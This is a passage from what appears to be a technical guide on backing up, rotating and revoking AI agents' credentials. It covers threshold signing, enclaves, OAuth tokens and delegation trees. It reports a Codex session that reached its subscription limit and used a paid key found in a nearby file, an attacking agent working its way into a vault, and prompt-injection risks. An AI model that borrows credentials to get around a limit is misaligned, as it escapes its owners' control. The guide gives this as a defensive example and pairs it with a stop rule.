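| 1 | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| 2 | 72 | 40 | 112 − 97 = 15 |
| 3 | 87 | 60 | 147 − 97 = 50 |

The first two new shares give 2×77 − 15 = 139, and subtracting 97 leaves 42. A thief who combines the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one gets 2×57 − 15 = 99, or 2 after subtracting 97. The two shares lie on different lines, so together they reveal nothing about the secret.

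Nobody needs to know the secret to refresh the shares, and no single person has to choose the random values used to change them. In *Pivot* (2026), a design for servers that jointly use a secret key, every server contributes random values, and one honest server is enough to make the new shares unpredictable. The old shares stay in use until the switch is complete. Each request includes the number of the current set so that servers don't combine shares from different sets.

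The holders then have to erase their old shares. If the second holder leaves 72 in a forgotten backup, a thief who already has 57 can still calculate 42.

Refreshing the shares also doesn't help once somebody has rebuilt the secret, because the new line still gives the same secret, 42. The owner then has to replace the secret by moving the money to a new wallet or re-encrypting the data with a new key. Re-encrypting can't protect encrypted files that the thief has already copied.

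### Signing without rebuilding the key

To pay a bill from a wallet whose key is in shares, somebody could rebuild the key and sign with it, but the computer doing this would briefly hold the whole key. Threshold signing avoids that. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, describe one method:

1. Each participating signer picks secret random numbers for this signature and publishes commitments, which fix the numbers without revealing them.
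2. A coordinator sends the signers the message and all the commitments. Each signer uses its share of the key to calculate part of the signature, and the coordinator adds the parts together.

The addition works because a Schnorr signature contains the number r + c × key, where r is random and c depends partly on the message. In the running example, the key is 2×57 − 72. Suppose c is 5 and the two signers choose 10 and 20 as their random numbers. Leaving out FROST's extra protection against forgery, they calculate:

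```
signer 1:   10 + 5 × (2×57) =  580  →  95
signer 2:   20 − 5 × 72     = −340  →  48
sum:        95 + 48         =  143  →  46

one signer with the whole key:
            30 + 5 × 42     =  240  →  46
```

The result is the same, and neither signer has revealed a share. Their random numbers hide the shares, so the signers must never reuse those numbers.

If one computer generates the key and splits it, that computer has the whole key at first, and Connolly and colleagues require it to delete the key afterwards. Alternatively, the signers can generate their shares jointly, so that no computer ever has the whole key. FROST prevents forgeries as long as an attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold, although one uncooperative signer can hold up a signature.

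The website agent's wallet could require two of three key shares to sign a payment. The agent's software would hold one share, a broker run by a different company would hold another, and the owner would keep the third offline. The agent and the broker would sign everyday payments. If a crash destroyed the agent's share, the broker and the owner could still move the money.

The broker's signature adds little if the broker signs whatever it receives. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing it. In a payment system, this can include confirming that the right people intended the payment. A broker without such checks would have co-signed the transfer that emptied Lobstar Wilde's wallet.

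Threshold signing is mature enough to use, but its standardization is at an early stage. The FROST document is informational and is labeled "not a standard". *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited public submissions in January 2026. Teams had presented 60 preliminary designs by mid-October, but NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. Submitters must discuss how their scheme could recover from an attacker who corrupts one holder after another, but they don't have to include a recovery method.

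### Who should hold the shares

Every backup protects against loss and gives a thief another way in. How much it does of each depends on how many copies or shares there are and how many a thief needs. As an invented example, suppose that each year, each storage place has a 5% chance of losing what it holds and a 2% chance of a theft, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance the owner loses the secret | Chance a thief gets it |
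|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 2% |
| Three full copies | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Three shares, all needed | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Three full copies almost eliminate loss but nearly triple the risk of theft. Requiring all three shares has the opposite effect. The two-of-three arrangement lowers both risks compared with a single copy, but only because the storage places are independent. If all three shares are in one vault, a single failure or break-in affects them all, and the risks of loss and theft return to 5% and 2%.

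Three sessions of one agent that use the same store are no safer than that vault. They run the same software, usually on the same model, and load the same files. A thief who reads the store gets all three shares, and a hostile email that gets one session to give up its share will probably work on the others. Separate keys don't solve this either. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which builds agents whose identity depends on a key registered on a public ledger, requires the agent's key to differ from the key used to vouch for its inputs, but acknowledges that one operator may hold both.

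The shares are safer with holders who are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The owner might keep one share on paper in a safe, give one to a colleague in another city, and leave one with a lawyer or a custody company. The agent doesn't need one unless it signs payments. Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", since such people are less likely to conspire. Even so, the colleague and the lawyer could together take the money without the owner. Shamir also suggested giving more shares to more important people. An owner with two shares could recover the secret alone, but so could anyone who stole both from the owner's safe.

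When the colleague leaves the company, nobody can be sure that they deleted their share, so the remaining holders should refresh their own shares and give the colleague's replacement a new one.

### Wallets that can change their signer

A single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) contrasts this with smart accounts, which are programs on the ledger that hold money and check each request against rules. The owner can write a smart account so that the signing key can be replaced without changing the address or moving the money. With an ordinary account, the owner has to move everything to a new address and tell everyone who pays into the old one.

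PolicyLayer's *What is Agent Wallet Recovery?* describes smart accounts in which trusted guardians can approve a new key, and others in which a new key takes effect only after a delay. A design that combines the two could work like this:

1. The owner names three guardians and lets any two of them request a new key.
2. The agent loses its key, and two guardians submit a request.
3. The account waits three days, during which anyone can see the request on the ledger.
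4. If the owner doesn't cancel the request, the account accepts the new key and stops accepting the old one.

The delay gives the owner time to stop dishonest guardians, but only if someone is watching for recovery requests. Alerts should go to the owner, not to a memoryless agent. The agent's key also shouldn't be able to cancel a request, because anyone who stole the key could then block recovery indefinitely.

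| | Ordinary account with one key | Key split for threshold signing | Smart account with guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its key or share | The money is stuck unless a backup exists | The other holders can sign | Guardians install a new key after the delay |
| A thief gets the agent's key or share | The thief can take everything at once | The thief needs another share or a careless co-signer | The thief can spend up to the account's limits |
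| Changing who can sign | Move the money to a new address | Refresh the shares and keep the address | Change the setting and keep the address |
| Risks from the backup | A thief finds a copy | Two holders collude | Guardians collude, or the program has a flaw |

Guardians with a three-day delay work well for recovering from a lost key but are slow to respond to a stolen one, so the account also needs a spending cap or a way for the owner to freeze it immediately. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* warns that a smart account with badly designed rules can be as risky as a single key.

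The owner has to set up the recovery route before anything goes wrong. In the system from *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, the agent can derive a new key from its old one, but this doesn't help after a theft because the thief can derive the same new key. Recovery would need fresh randomness and an approval route the thief can't use. The paper suggests registering a recovery key when the agent is created or relying on a separate threshold group. The deployed version has neither, so an owner whose key is stolen has to abandon the identity and start again.

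### Enclaves that release credentials later

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer where a program can run in memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. The processor can also attest to which program is running. An agent's software can generate a password in an enclave and keep it secret from everyone, including the agent's principal, until some condition is met.

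A group from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which works on Ethereum, tried this in 2024 for an unusual reason. They wanted to prove that no person was secretly operating their agent. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe an earlier chatbot, Truth Terminal, as independently managing its own Twitter account and wallet. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* objects that the creator of such an agent also has the credentials, so outsiders can't tell who is acting. The group's own agent, TEE_HEE, went live on October 29, 2024, according to Phala, whose enclave software it used. It took over its accounts in stages:

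1. The developers gave the enclave the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated inside the enclave.
2. The program signed in to Twitter, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address. It removed any phone number, connected apps and existing sessions.
3. It obtained an OAuth token for posting, and the agent then posted every 30 minutes.
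4. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to a log that the administrator could read.

The last step works like escrow, with a program as the escrow holder. The first two steps are a useful checklist for any owner who takes over an account from an agent, because the owner has to close the same other ways into the account.

A fixed date is a crude condition for releasing a password. If the agent had started posting abuse on the first day, the developers could have cut the machine's power, but that would not have given them the password. Nous Research doesn't explain what would have happened to the credentials if the machine had failed before the seventh day. The wallet's private key was supposed to stay in the enclave, so the timed release may not have given access to the money. Printing a password to a log creates a new copy, so the owner should change the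 password right after using it.

An owner who wants a similar arrangement for ordinary work could let any two of three named people trigger the release at any time, with the timer as a fallback. The enclave's program should also keep an encrypted copy of the secret on another machine, and the same people should be able to recover the decryption key.

Later products use enclaves mainly to keep keys away from the agent. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Coinbase's Agentic Wallet does this to guard against prompt injection. The owner still needs to ask the provider how recovery works.

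*Internalising the Identity Primitive* considers putting an agent's key in an enclave or splitting it among several machines so that no single operator could seize it. If the agent could also earn money and copy itself, the operator would lose the current means of stopping it. The paper therefore treats a group's ability to pause the agent by vote as a prerequisite for letting it do both.

### A restoration test

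The owner can find out whether a backup works only by restoring something from it. A test for the website example could go like this:

1. Set up a low-value version of each arrangement, such as a spare hosting account, one encrypted file and a wallet holding $5.
2. End the agent's session and block its access to the secret store, so that the recovery can't depend on the agent.
3. Give the written instructions and a clean computer to someone who did not set up the backup.
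4. Have that person reset the account through the owner's email, then decrypt the file and compare it with the original.
5. Have them recover the wallet, check its address against the register of grants, and send a small payment from it.
6. Repeat the wallet recovery with each holder absent in turn, because a test with the first two holders says nothing about the third share.
7. Try some recoveries that should fail, such as using one share alone, combining an old share with a new one, or requesting a new key from the agent's account.
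8. Record the date, how long each recovery took and what went wrong.

Nunes's team finished its five-hour recovery by checking that the original address was active and the $5 was accessible. A small outgoing payment proves control of an address, but looking up its balance doesn't, because anyone can do that on a public ledger.

A test that rebuilds a real secret puts a full copy on the computer used, so the owner should replace the secret afterwards. Threshold signing and guardians are easier to test because the holders can sign a small payment or change a signer without exposing the key. The owner should repeat the test whenever a holder leaves or gets a new device, and after every refresh, because a holder may have saved the new share in the wrong place.

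## Rotating credentials without breaking or confusing the agent

Replacing a credential can break every program that depends on it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the risk of outages as the reason teams don't rotate leaked secrets. A planned rotation avoids most outages by keeping the old credential working until every program has switched to the new one.

### The order of a planned rotation

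Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is a convenient example because it lets a user hold two access keys at once. Ilac, a manager there, describes most of the steps below. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v3.0.0 L1*, a copy of a widely used security checklist, adds the waiting period in step 4.

1. Find every program that uses the old key. The register of grants is a starting point, but it may be incomplete. AWS's *Manage IAM access keys securely* recommends searching its activity log, CloudTrail, for where and how each key is used.
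2. Create the new key and leave the old one working.
3. Move each program to the new key and check that it still does its job.
4. Wait several days, then check whether anything has used the old key.
5. Deactivate the old key. AWS now refuses it, but an administrator can switch it back on.
6. Delete the old key once everything has run without it for a while.

Deactivating the old key before deleting it lets the administrator undo the change. If a program that still uses the old key breaks, Tenable advises reactivating the key, moving the program to the new one and then deactivating the old key again. Some services only offer deletion, so the administrator should check for longer that nothing still uses the old key before deleting it. Others allow only one key at a time, which makes a short interruption hard to avoid.

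### What the overlap costs

The period when both keys work is called the overlap. In this invented example, a company replaces the key to its file storage:

| Date | What happens | Working keys |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The administrator checks a week of logs and finds two users, a report agent and a dashboard | Old |
| January 12 | The administrator creates a new key and moves both programs to it | Old and new |
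| January 15 | The old key appears in the log at 6 a.m. because the report agent found it in a notes file. The administrator deletes it from the file | Old and new |
| January 22 | Nothing has used the old key for a week, so the administrator deactivates it | New |
| February 1 | A monthly invoice script fails. The administrator reactivates the old key for two hours and moves the script | Old and new, for two hours |
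| March 2 | The March invoices went out normally, so the administrator deletes the old key | New |

The administrator missed the invoice script because it hadn't run during the week covered by the logs. The log search should go back at least as far as the longest gap between jobs. An alarm on refused calls, which AWS also recommends, would have reported the script's failure on February 1 even if nobody had been waiting for the invoices.

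The main overlap lasted ten days, and anyone with a stolen copy of the old key could have used it throughout. If the key had allowed spending of $200 an hour, like the shop credential in the earlier example, the overlap could have increased the loss by as much as $48,000. A shorter overlap reduces that risk but makes breakage more likely. After a known theft, the owner should usually disable the key first and accept the outage.

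### When an agent finds a dead key

An ordinary program usually reads its key from one place, so replacing the key there and restarting the program is enough. A memoryless agent may pick up the old key from a note, a reopened transcript, a saved command or an environment variable that a running program still holds. During step 3, the administrator should restart the agent's sessions and search its files for the old key. The agent's notes should refer to the key only by a handle such as "report-storage", which can stay the same through every rotation.

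An agent told about a rotation in chat won't remember it in a later session. It will see only that a service has refused its call, and may try to get around the refusal by looking for another key. A Codex session did something similar when it reached its subscription limit and switched to a paid key from a nearby file.

Agents can be very good at getting past errors. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes an attacking agent whose requests to a Microsoft vault failed because they named the wrong software version. The agent corrected them and got in about 28 seconds later. It was working for thieves, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would look for a spare credential. But users want the same persistence when an agent is fixing a broken program.

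Simple retries can also do damage. *AI Agent Crash Recovery* (Mojabi, 2026) describes three agents that shared an account on a gateway, a program that passes on their calls. One agent's OAuth token expired, and the agent's retries led the gateway to limit the account's requests. All three agents lost their sessions and weeks of accumulated context. Mojabi needed two hours to restore them from a backup that the software had made without Mojabi's knowledge.

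Because a new session doesn't remember the rotation, the explanation has to arrive with the failure. Services often return only a generic message such as "invalid key". The broker or the agent's software can replace it with something more useful:

```
{
  "error": "credential_retired",
  "credential": "report-storage",
  "old_key_ends_in": "7Q2F",
  "retired_on": "2027-01-22",
  "reason": "planned rotation",
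  "next_step": "Fetch report-storage from the secret store
                once. If that fails, stop and tell the owner.",
  "owner": "storage administrator"
}
```

The last characters of the old key help a person find the file it came from. The message should never contain the new key or a link to a login page. Otherwise an attacker could imitate the message and trick the agent into entering a password on a fake site.

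The agent also needs a standing rule about when to stop:

```
If a service rejects a credential, fetch the current version
from the secret store once and repeat the call once. If the
service rejects that too, stop all work that needs the service.
Save finished work, then report the credential's name and the
error. Do not look for, create or borrow another credential.
```

The rule applies only when a service rejects the credential itself. If the service is down or has received too many requests, the software should wait and retry a limited number of times. If an access token has merely expired, the software can renew it without involving the model.

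Software should enforce the rule as well. After the second rejection, the broker can block further calls to that service and alert the owner directly. Keeping other keys out of the agent's environment makes the agent much less likely to use one as a workaround.

### Two sessions and one refresh token

Some authorization servers rotate refresh tokens automatically: each time a client uses its refresh token, the server issues a new one and invalidates the old one. RFC 9700, the IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, requires either this method or sender-constrained refresh tokens for public clients. Public clients are programs, such as laptop apps, that can't securely store a secret to identify themselves.

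Rotation lets the server detect some thefts, but it can also lock out an agent that runs two sessions at once. Suppose that sessions A and B of the calendar agent both load refresh token R1 from the same file:

1. At 8:00, A sends R1 to the authorization server. The server returns a one-hour access token and a new refresh token, R2, and marks R1 as used.
2. At 8:01, B sends R1, because nobody has told it about R2.
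3. The server recognises R1 as a used token and revokes R2.
4. At 9:00, A's access token expires. A sends R2, and the server refuses it.

Neither session can now renew its access, and the owner has to approve the agent again.

The server revokes R2 because it can't determine which of the two callers is legitimate. If a thief stole R1 and used it first, the thief now holds R2 and the real agent is the one sending R1. Refusing only R1 would then lock out the agent and leave the thief connected. Revoking R2 as well stops the thief in either case.

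Not every server revokes the whole token family (all the refresh tokens that come from one approval) by default. Django OAuth Toolkit is a library for building authorization servers. Its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* describes rotation as on by default, but an administrator has to switch on family revocation. Without that setting, a thief who uses refresh token R1 before the agent does can keep getting new tokens.

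The detection also requires both the thief and the agent to use the token. If a thief copies the refresh token of an agent that nobody runs any more, they can renew it indefinitely without triggering an alarm, unless the grant has an expiry date.

A single session can also trigger the alarm. If it crashes after the server issues R2 but before the software saves R2, the next session will load R1 from disk, and its use of R1 will look like theft. Some servers allow for this by accepting the old token for a few seconds after issuing the new one, but a thief can also use the old token during that time.

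One remedy is to give each session its own grant, with its own refresh token. Sessions then can't collide, and the owner can revoke one without affecting the others. But the owner has to approve every new session, which defeats the purpose of an agent that starts by itself each morning. A daily agent would also accumulate 365 grants a year unless somebody removed them.

The other remedy is to let only a broker refresh. The broker holds the only refresh token, and sessions request access from it. If A and B send requests at once, the broker refreshes once, saves R2 and then serves both. This suits unattended agents better, but the broker becomes a single point of failure. If the operator runs two copies for reliability, they need a shared lock to avoid the same collision.

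Sender-constrained refresh tokens are a third option, because RFC 9700 doesn't require the server to rotate them. If the server doesn't, two sessions could share one token without invalidating it, but they would also have to share the private key the token is bound to.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

The best independent data come from *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, which had been public for an average of 12 months. They emailed the sites' owners, then checked daily for two weeks, and again after about six months, which keys were still visible and which still worked.

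Companies that sell secret-detection software have published larger counts. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Truffle Security retested leaked AWS keys for *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*. In an older, undated Truffle Security study, *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed 10,000 secrets from GitHub for a month.

| Source | Secrets tested | When retested | Still working |
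|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 website keys whose owners the researchers tried to warn | 172 days after the warning | 56% |
| GitGuardian | Secrets confirmed as valid in 2022 | January 2026 | 64% |
| Truffle Security | 10,616 AWS keys first found between 2022 and 2026 | August 2026 | 88% |
| Leon | 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub | 31 days after the leak | 74% |

These figures differ because the samples differ, and vendors benefit from alarming figures, but all four support the same conclusion. In the two weeks after the warnings from Demir and colleagues, the number of visible keys fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. Many owners apparently thought deleting the key from the page was enough. Others may have kept a key active because several systems used it.

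Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that the median working credential had been public for 784 days, but the study counted only credentials that still worked, so it doesn't show what share of owners had revoked theirs. The tests were also run in July 2026 on a copy of GitHub from August 2025, so every credential had been public for at least about 354 days.

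The 88% figure for AWS keys includes some that AWS had already restricted after detecting the leak. These keys can still sign in but can do less. Many of the accounts also look abandoned, since the median readable bill for July was three cents.

Truffle Security found a newer key alongside the leaked one for 13.7% of the users whose other keys it could list. The company presents this as evidence that rotation is rare. But a finished rotation would have removed the old key from the sample, so some of the 13.7% may be unfinished rotations.

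### How quickly thieves use them

In August and September 2026, hrbrmstr left decoy AWS keys in .env files on machines open to the internet (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). Twice, a thief tried a stolen key on Amazon's AI service ten seconds after taking it. The attempts failed because the decoys had no permissions. The thief's software also looked for the configuration files of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools.

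Keys in public code are found almost as quickly. A researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys to GitHub and saw the first attempts to use them within minutes. Almost all the attempts came from one company, so the first stranger to test a key isn't necessarily a criminal.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets and then act inside the victims' accounts. In the case Help Net Security describes, an agent was extracting data within five minutes of starting its search. The five minutes cover only the attack, and the secret may have been public for much longer. Together with the data on old keys, this case suggests that a leaked key can go unnoticed for years and then be exploited within minutes.

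### A schedule or a new credential for each run

Tenable's *Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* gives the usual rule for AWS keys. If a key leaks at a random moment in a 90-day cycle, a thief can use it for 45 days on average. With nightly rotation the average is 12 hours, and with a credential that lasts an hour it is 30 minutes. None of these lifetimes would stop a thief who acts within ten seconds, but shorter ones limit how long the theft can continue.

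Secret managers such as HashiCorp's Vault can create a credential for each run and attach a lease, which is a time limit that the software can extend or cancel. An agent that reads a sales database every morning might use one like this:

1. The software that launches the agent proves its identity to Vault and asks for a read-only database login.
2. Vault creates a new database user with a random password. It returns the login with a lease ID and a lifetime of one hour.
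3. If the job runs long, the software renews the lease, up to a maximum that the administrator has set. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that an extension counts from the moment of renewal. Asking for an hour after 40 minutes therefore gives a total of 100 minutes, not two hours.
4. When the session ends, the software cancels the lease and Vault disables the login. If the session crashes first, the login stops working when the lease runs out.

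This suits memoryless agents because a login left in yesterday's notes no longer works, and administrators can tell from the database log which session made each query. When an administrator revokes a token in OpenBao, a secret manager derived from Vault, OpenBao also cancels every lease created with that token. If each session has its own token, the administrator can withdraw all of a session's leased credentials at once by revoking its token.

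The software has to be set up to cancel leases. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* describes a Java tool that cancels them when a program shuts down, unless this feature is turned off, which leaves the credentials valid. For smaller jobs, fnox's *HashiCorp Vault* shows how a command-line tool can supply a one-hour database login to a single command.

| | Scheduled rotation | New credential for each run |
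|---|---|---|
| Old copy in a note | Works until the next rotation | Stops working after the run or when the lease ends |
| Moving users over | Needed every time | Not needed |
| If the secret manager fails | Agents with a current key continue | New runs can't start |
| Support from the service | Needs replaceable keys | Needs a way to create credentials on demand |

Many services can't create credentials on demand, and storing an ordinary API key in Vault doesn't add that ability. HashiCorp says its store for arbitrary secrets issues no leases. To create temporary database credentials, Vault also needs a powerful database login, which the administrator still has to protect and rotate. Leased credentials are the better choice for databases and cloud accounts that support them, and scheduled rotation remains useful for everything else.

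### When rotation adds little

Rotation doesn't help much if the new key leaks in the same way as the old one. A company that rotates its keys every 90 days but puts each new one in a public .env file gives thieves the new key every time, so it has to close the leak first.

Scheduled rotation does not stop an agent from misusing its access, because the agent receives the new key along with everyone else. Rotating a forgotten agent's token only renews access it no longer needs, so the owner should revoke the token instead.

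If nothing uses a key, creating a replacement just adds another secret to protect. The administrator can instead deactivate the key, wait long enough to see whether a monthly or yearly job still needs it, and then delete it.

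## Revoking a credential and everything derived from it

An API key is fairly easy to revoke, because the service that accepts it usually also keeps the list of valid keys. OAuth tokens are harder to revoke, because one server issues them, another accepts them, and an agent may have exchanged its token for further tokens that other agents now hold.

Suppose the calendar's owner decides at 07:02 to stop the calendar agent, whose access token lasts until 07:15. The owner opens the provider's security page and clicks "remove access". This is what typically happens next:

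1. The authorization server withdraws the agent's grant and invalidates its refresh token.
2. The server passes the news to its other machines. Until they all have it, one of them may still renew the agent's access.
3. The agent calls the calendar service with the access token it already has.
4. If the calendar service asks the authorization server about every token, it refuses the call. If it checks only the token's signature, audience and expiry, it returns the events.
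5. At 07:15 the token expires. The agent's software tries to renew it, and the authorization server refuses.

Depending on how the service does step 4, the owner's click takes effect within seconds or after 13 minutes.

### Handing a token back

Software can also revoke its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request in which the client identifies itself to the authorization server and sends it the token. The server checks that it issued the token to that client, then invalidates it.

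The revocation request has to contain the token itself, so a fingerprint in the register of grants isn't enough. A memoryless agent that has lost its token can't revoke it this way, but a broker can because it still has the token. The owner can always use the security page.

The server returns the same success code (200) whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one, so a script that sends a garbled token gets a success code while the real token keeps working. If the server returns 503 (unavailable), the client must assume the token still exists and try again later.

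The effect of a revocation request also depends on which token the client sends. Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends support for revoking access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. When a client revokes only an access token, cancelling the refresh token is optional, so the client may be able to get a new access token a second later.

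The request handles one token at a time, which is awkward when nobody knows how many an agent has. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that would revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. That would cover forgotten grants but also interrupt the user's other applications. The draft's February version was set to expire on August 29, 2026.

### Why a signed token outlives the permission

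Many services check access tokens without contacting the authorization server. The calendar service, for example, verifies the token's signature with the authorization server's public key and reads the expiry time from the token. Revocation changes a record at the authorization server but doesn't change the token, so a revoked token still passes these checks until it expires.

For this reason, a deleted user could keep access to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, for up to an hour, according to the product's *Continuous access evaluation* page.

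The alternative is introspection, which Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662), describes. When a call comes in, the calendar service sends the token to the authorization server, which looks up its current state. For a revoked token the reply is short:

```
{ "active": false }
```

The server shouldn't return the reason the token is inactive, so an agent that needs to know its owner stopped it has to learn this from its broker or its own software.

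Introspection adds a network request to every call. To save time, services may cache the response, but a revoked token can then keep working until the cached response expires. If the calendar service checks a token at 07:01 and caches the response for ten minutes, the owner's revocation at 07:02 has no effect until 07:11. Richer forbids caching a response past the token's expiry and suggests that highly sensitive services not cache responses.

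### Sending the news to services

An authorization server can notify services of a revocation instead of waiting for them to ask. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of three standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how a transmitter, such as an authorization server, sends signed security events to receivers. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, such as "session revoked", and the third standard covers changes to accounts. A transmitter can push events to receivers or let them poll for events.

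*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) explicitly includes "robotic users". But implementers still need to agree on which parts to support. A profile meant to settle this went back for changes in September 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

Otsuka and colleagues describe a service receiving an event as soon as the authorization server decides to withdraw access. In practice, this can take longer. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response in Entra, its identity service, but its *Continuous access evaluation* page warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

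Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours where events can revoke them, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). The longer lifetime makes applications more stable because they renew tokens less often. But if the revocation event never arrives, a revoked token could keep working for more than a day.

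There are few independent measurements of revocation times. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes tests in which Fabian Bader timed revocation for both kinds of token in 15 scenarios. Some ordinary tokens also stopped working early, for example after an administrator disabled the account. Bader ran the tests only once, so the results don't show how much the delays vary.

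A revocation event can also reach its receiver without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each meant to update four gateways that checked agents' calls. The researchers then blocked traffic between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else running.

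The cut-off receiver accepted the event, stored it and reported success. Its four gateways still had the old permission. They received 112 of the 225 calls and let them all through, and each of those 112 calls wrote a file or a database row. When the researchers removed the block, the gateways got the update and refused every call. All 30 repetitions gave the same result, as did another 30 on a fresh set of machines.

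The researchers chose which gateways to cut off, so the figure of 112 out of 225 (49.8%) doesn't measure how often such faults occur. But the test shows that an acknowledgement from a receiver is poor evidence that access has ended. A system should wait for confirmation from every gateway before it reports "revoked."

### Where the time goes

The revocation delay is the time between a decision to revoke and the last moment the old authority still works. The total exposure, T in the earlier loss formula, also includes the time before that decision.

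In this invented example, a hostile invitation makes the calendar agent start copying private events at 06:50. The agent's software renews its 15-minute token at 07:00.

| Part | Example | Length | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert reaches the owner at 06:58 | 8 minutes | Alarms on unusual calls |
| Decision | The owner clicks at 07:02 | 4 minutes | A named person who may act alone, or automatic suspension |
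| Propagation | All the authorization servers know by 07:03 | 1 minute | Pushed events, fewer systems in between |
| Cached acceptance | The calendar service accepts the token until 07:15 | 12 minutes | Shorter tokens, online checks, heartbeats |

The revocation delay is 13 minutes and the total exposure is 25 minutes. With five-minute tokens, access would end at 07:05 and the exposure would fall to 15 minutes. If the calendar service used introspection and cached answers for at most a minute, access would end by 07:04. Neither change shortens the 12 minutes before the owner clicks, so after either one, better alarms would help more than a faster protocol.

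Pushed events can also shorten the time a calendar service relies on a cached acceptance, if the service acts on them. If it ignores them and checks only signatures, delivering them faster doesn't change how long it accepts the access token.

### Children that survive their parent

Revocation gets harder when the agent has sub-agents. Suppose the calendar agent has used token exchange to get tokens for two of them, and one of those has started another:

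```
calendar-owner
└── calendar-agent          token A, revoked at 07:02
    ├── summary-agent       token B, expires at 07:10
    └── room-agent          token C, expires at 07:30
        └── catering-agent  token D, expires at 07:40
```

Revoking A doesn't necessarily affect B, C or D. Each has its own signature and expiry time, and the calendar agent's name in the delegation chain gives the service no grounds to refuse them. If the authorization server never recorded which token came from which, introspection will still report B as active. If the server also doesn't check the original grant when it exchanges tokens, the room agent could trade C for a new token at 07:29 and keep renewing it indefinitely.

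*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), an April draft from two China Mobile employees, proposes a revocation request that names an agent instead of a token. The request includes a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 stops only the named agent, and −1 also stops everything beneath it. The same request can suspend an agent for a set number of seconds or remove only some of its scopes. The server replies with a list of the agents it revoked, the number of tokens it revoked and any failures.

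That would improve on a bare success code, but the draft leaves a lot out. It doesn't explain how a server finds sub-agents registered with another company, or how services learn of the change. Its example reply pairs "completed" with a count of events sent, which doesn't prove that gateways stopped accepting the tokens. Trying to revoke an agent a second time returns an error, so an administrator who repeats a request after losing the first reply might think the revocation had failed. The security section contains only "TBD", although anyone who could misuse this request could shut down a whole tree of agents.

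No working group backs the draft. It expired on October 29, 2026, and there seems to be no second version, so it is too early to base plans on it.

Sweeney's July draft requires the delegation server to invalidate a token within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. This is feasible because all the agents' calls go through the server, so it can refuse the next one itself. These deadlines are requirements, not measured times, and they don't cover a stolen copy of the underlying credential.

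Short-lived tokens can also revoke a whole tree of credentials without a list of its members, if each agent has to renew from its parent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that the delay then grows with depth. With five-minute tokens, a child could renew just before its revoked parent's token expires, and a grandchild could renew just before the child's does. The grandchild's token could then stay valid for almost 15 minutes after the parent was revoked.

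### An agent with a second grant

A cascade can also stop too much. Suppose a reporting agent uses the same summary agent for a different job, and the summary agent sends some of its work to a translation agent:

```
owner → calendar-agent  ─┐
                         ├→ summary-agent → translation-agent
owner → reporting-agent ─┘
```

If the owner withdraws the calendar agent's delegation to the summary agent, a simple cascade stops the summary and translation agents, and the reports fail. But the owner never withdrew the reporting agent's delegation, which still authorizes both.

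Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the individual delegation, which is one arrow in the diagram. An agent loses its authority only if every route from the owner to that agent used the withdrawn arrow. In their notation, where G is the whole graph, e is the withdrawn arrow and reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from the owner, the agents to stop are:

```
reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
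```

The backslash means "without". In the example, the owner can reach the same agents before and after the withdrawal, so no agent further down loses all authority. The summary agent should still lose whatever the calendar agent gave it and keep only what it received from the reporting agent.

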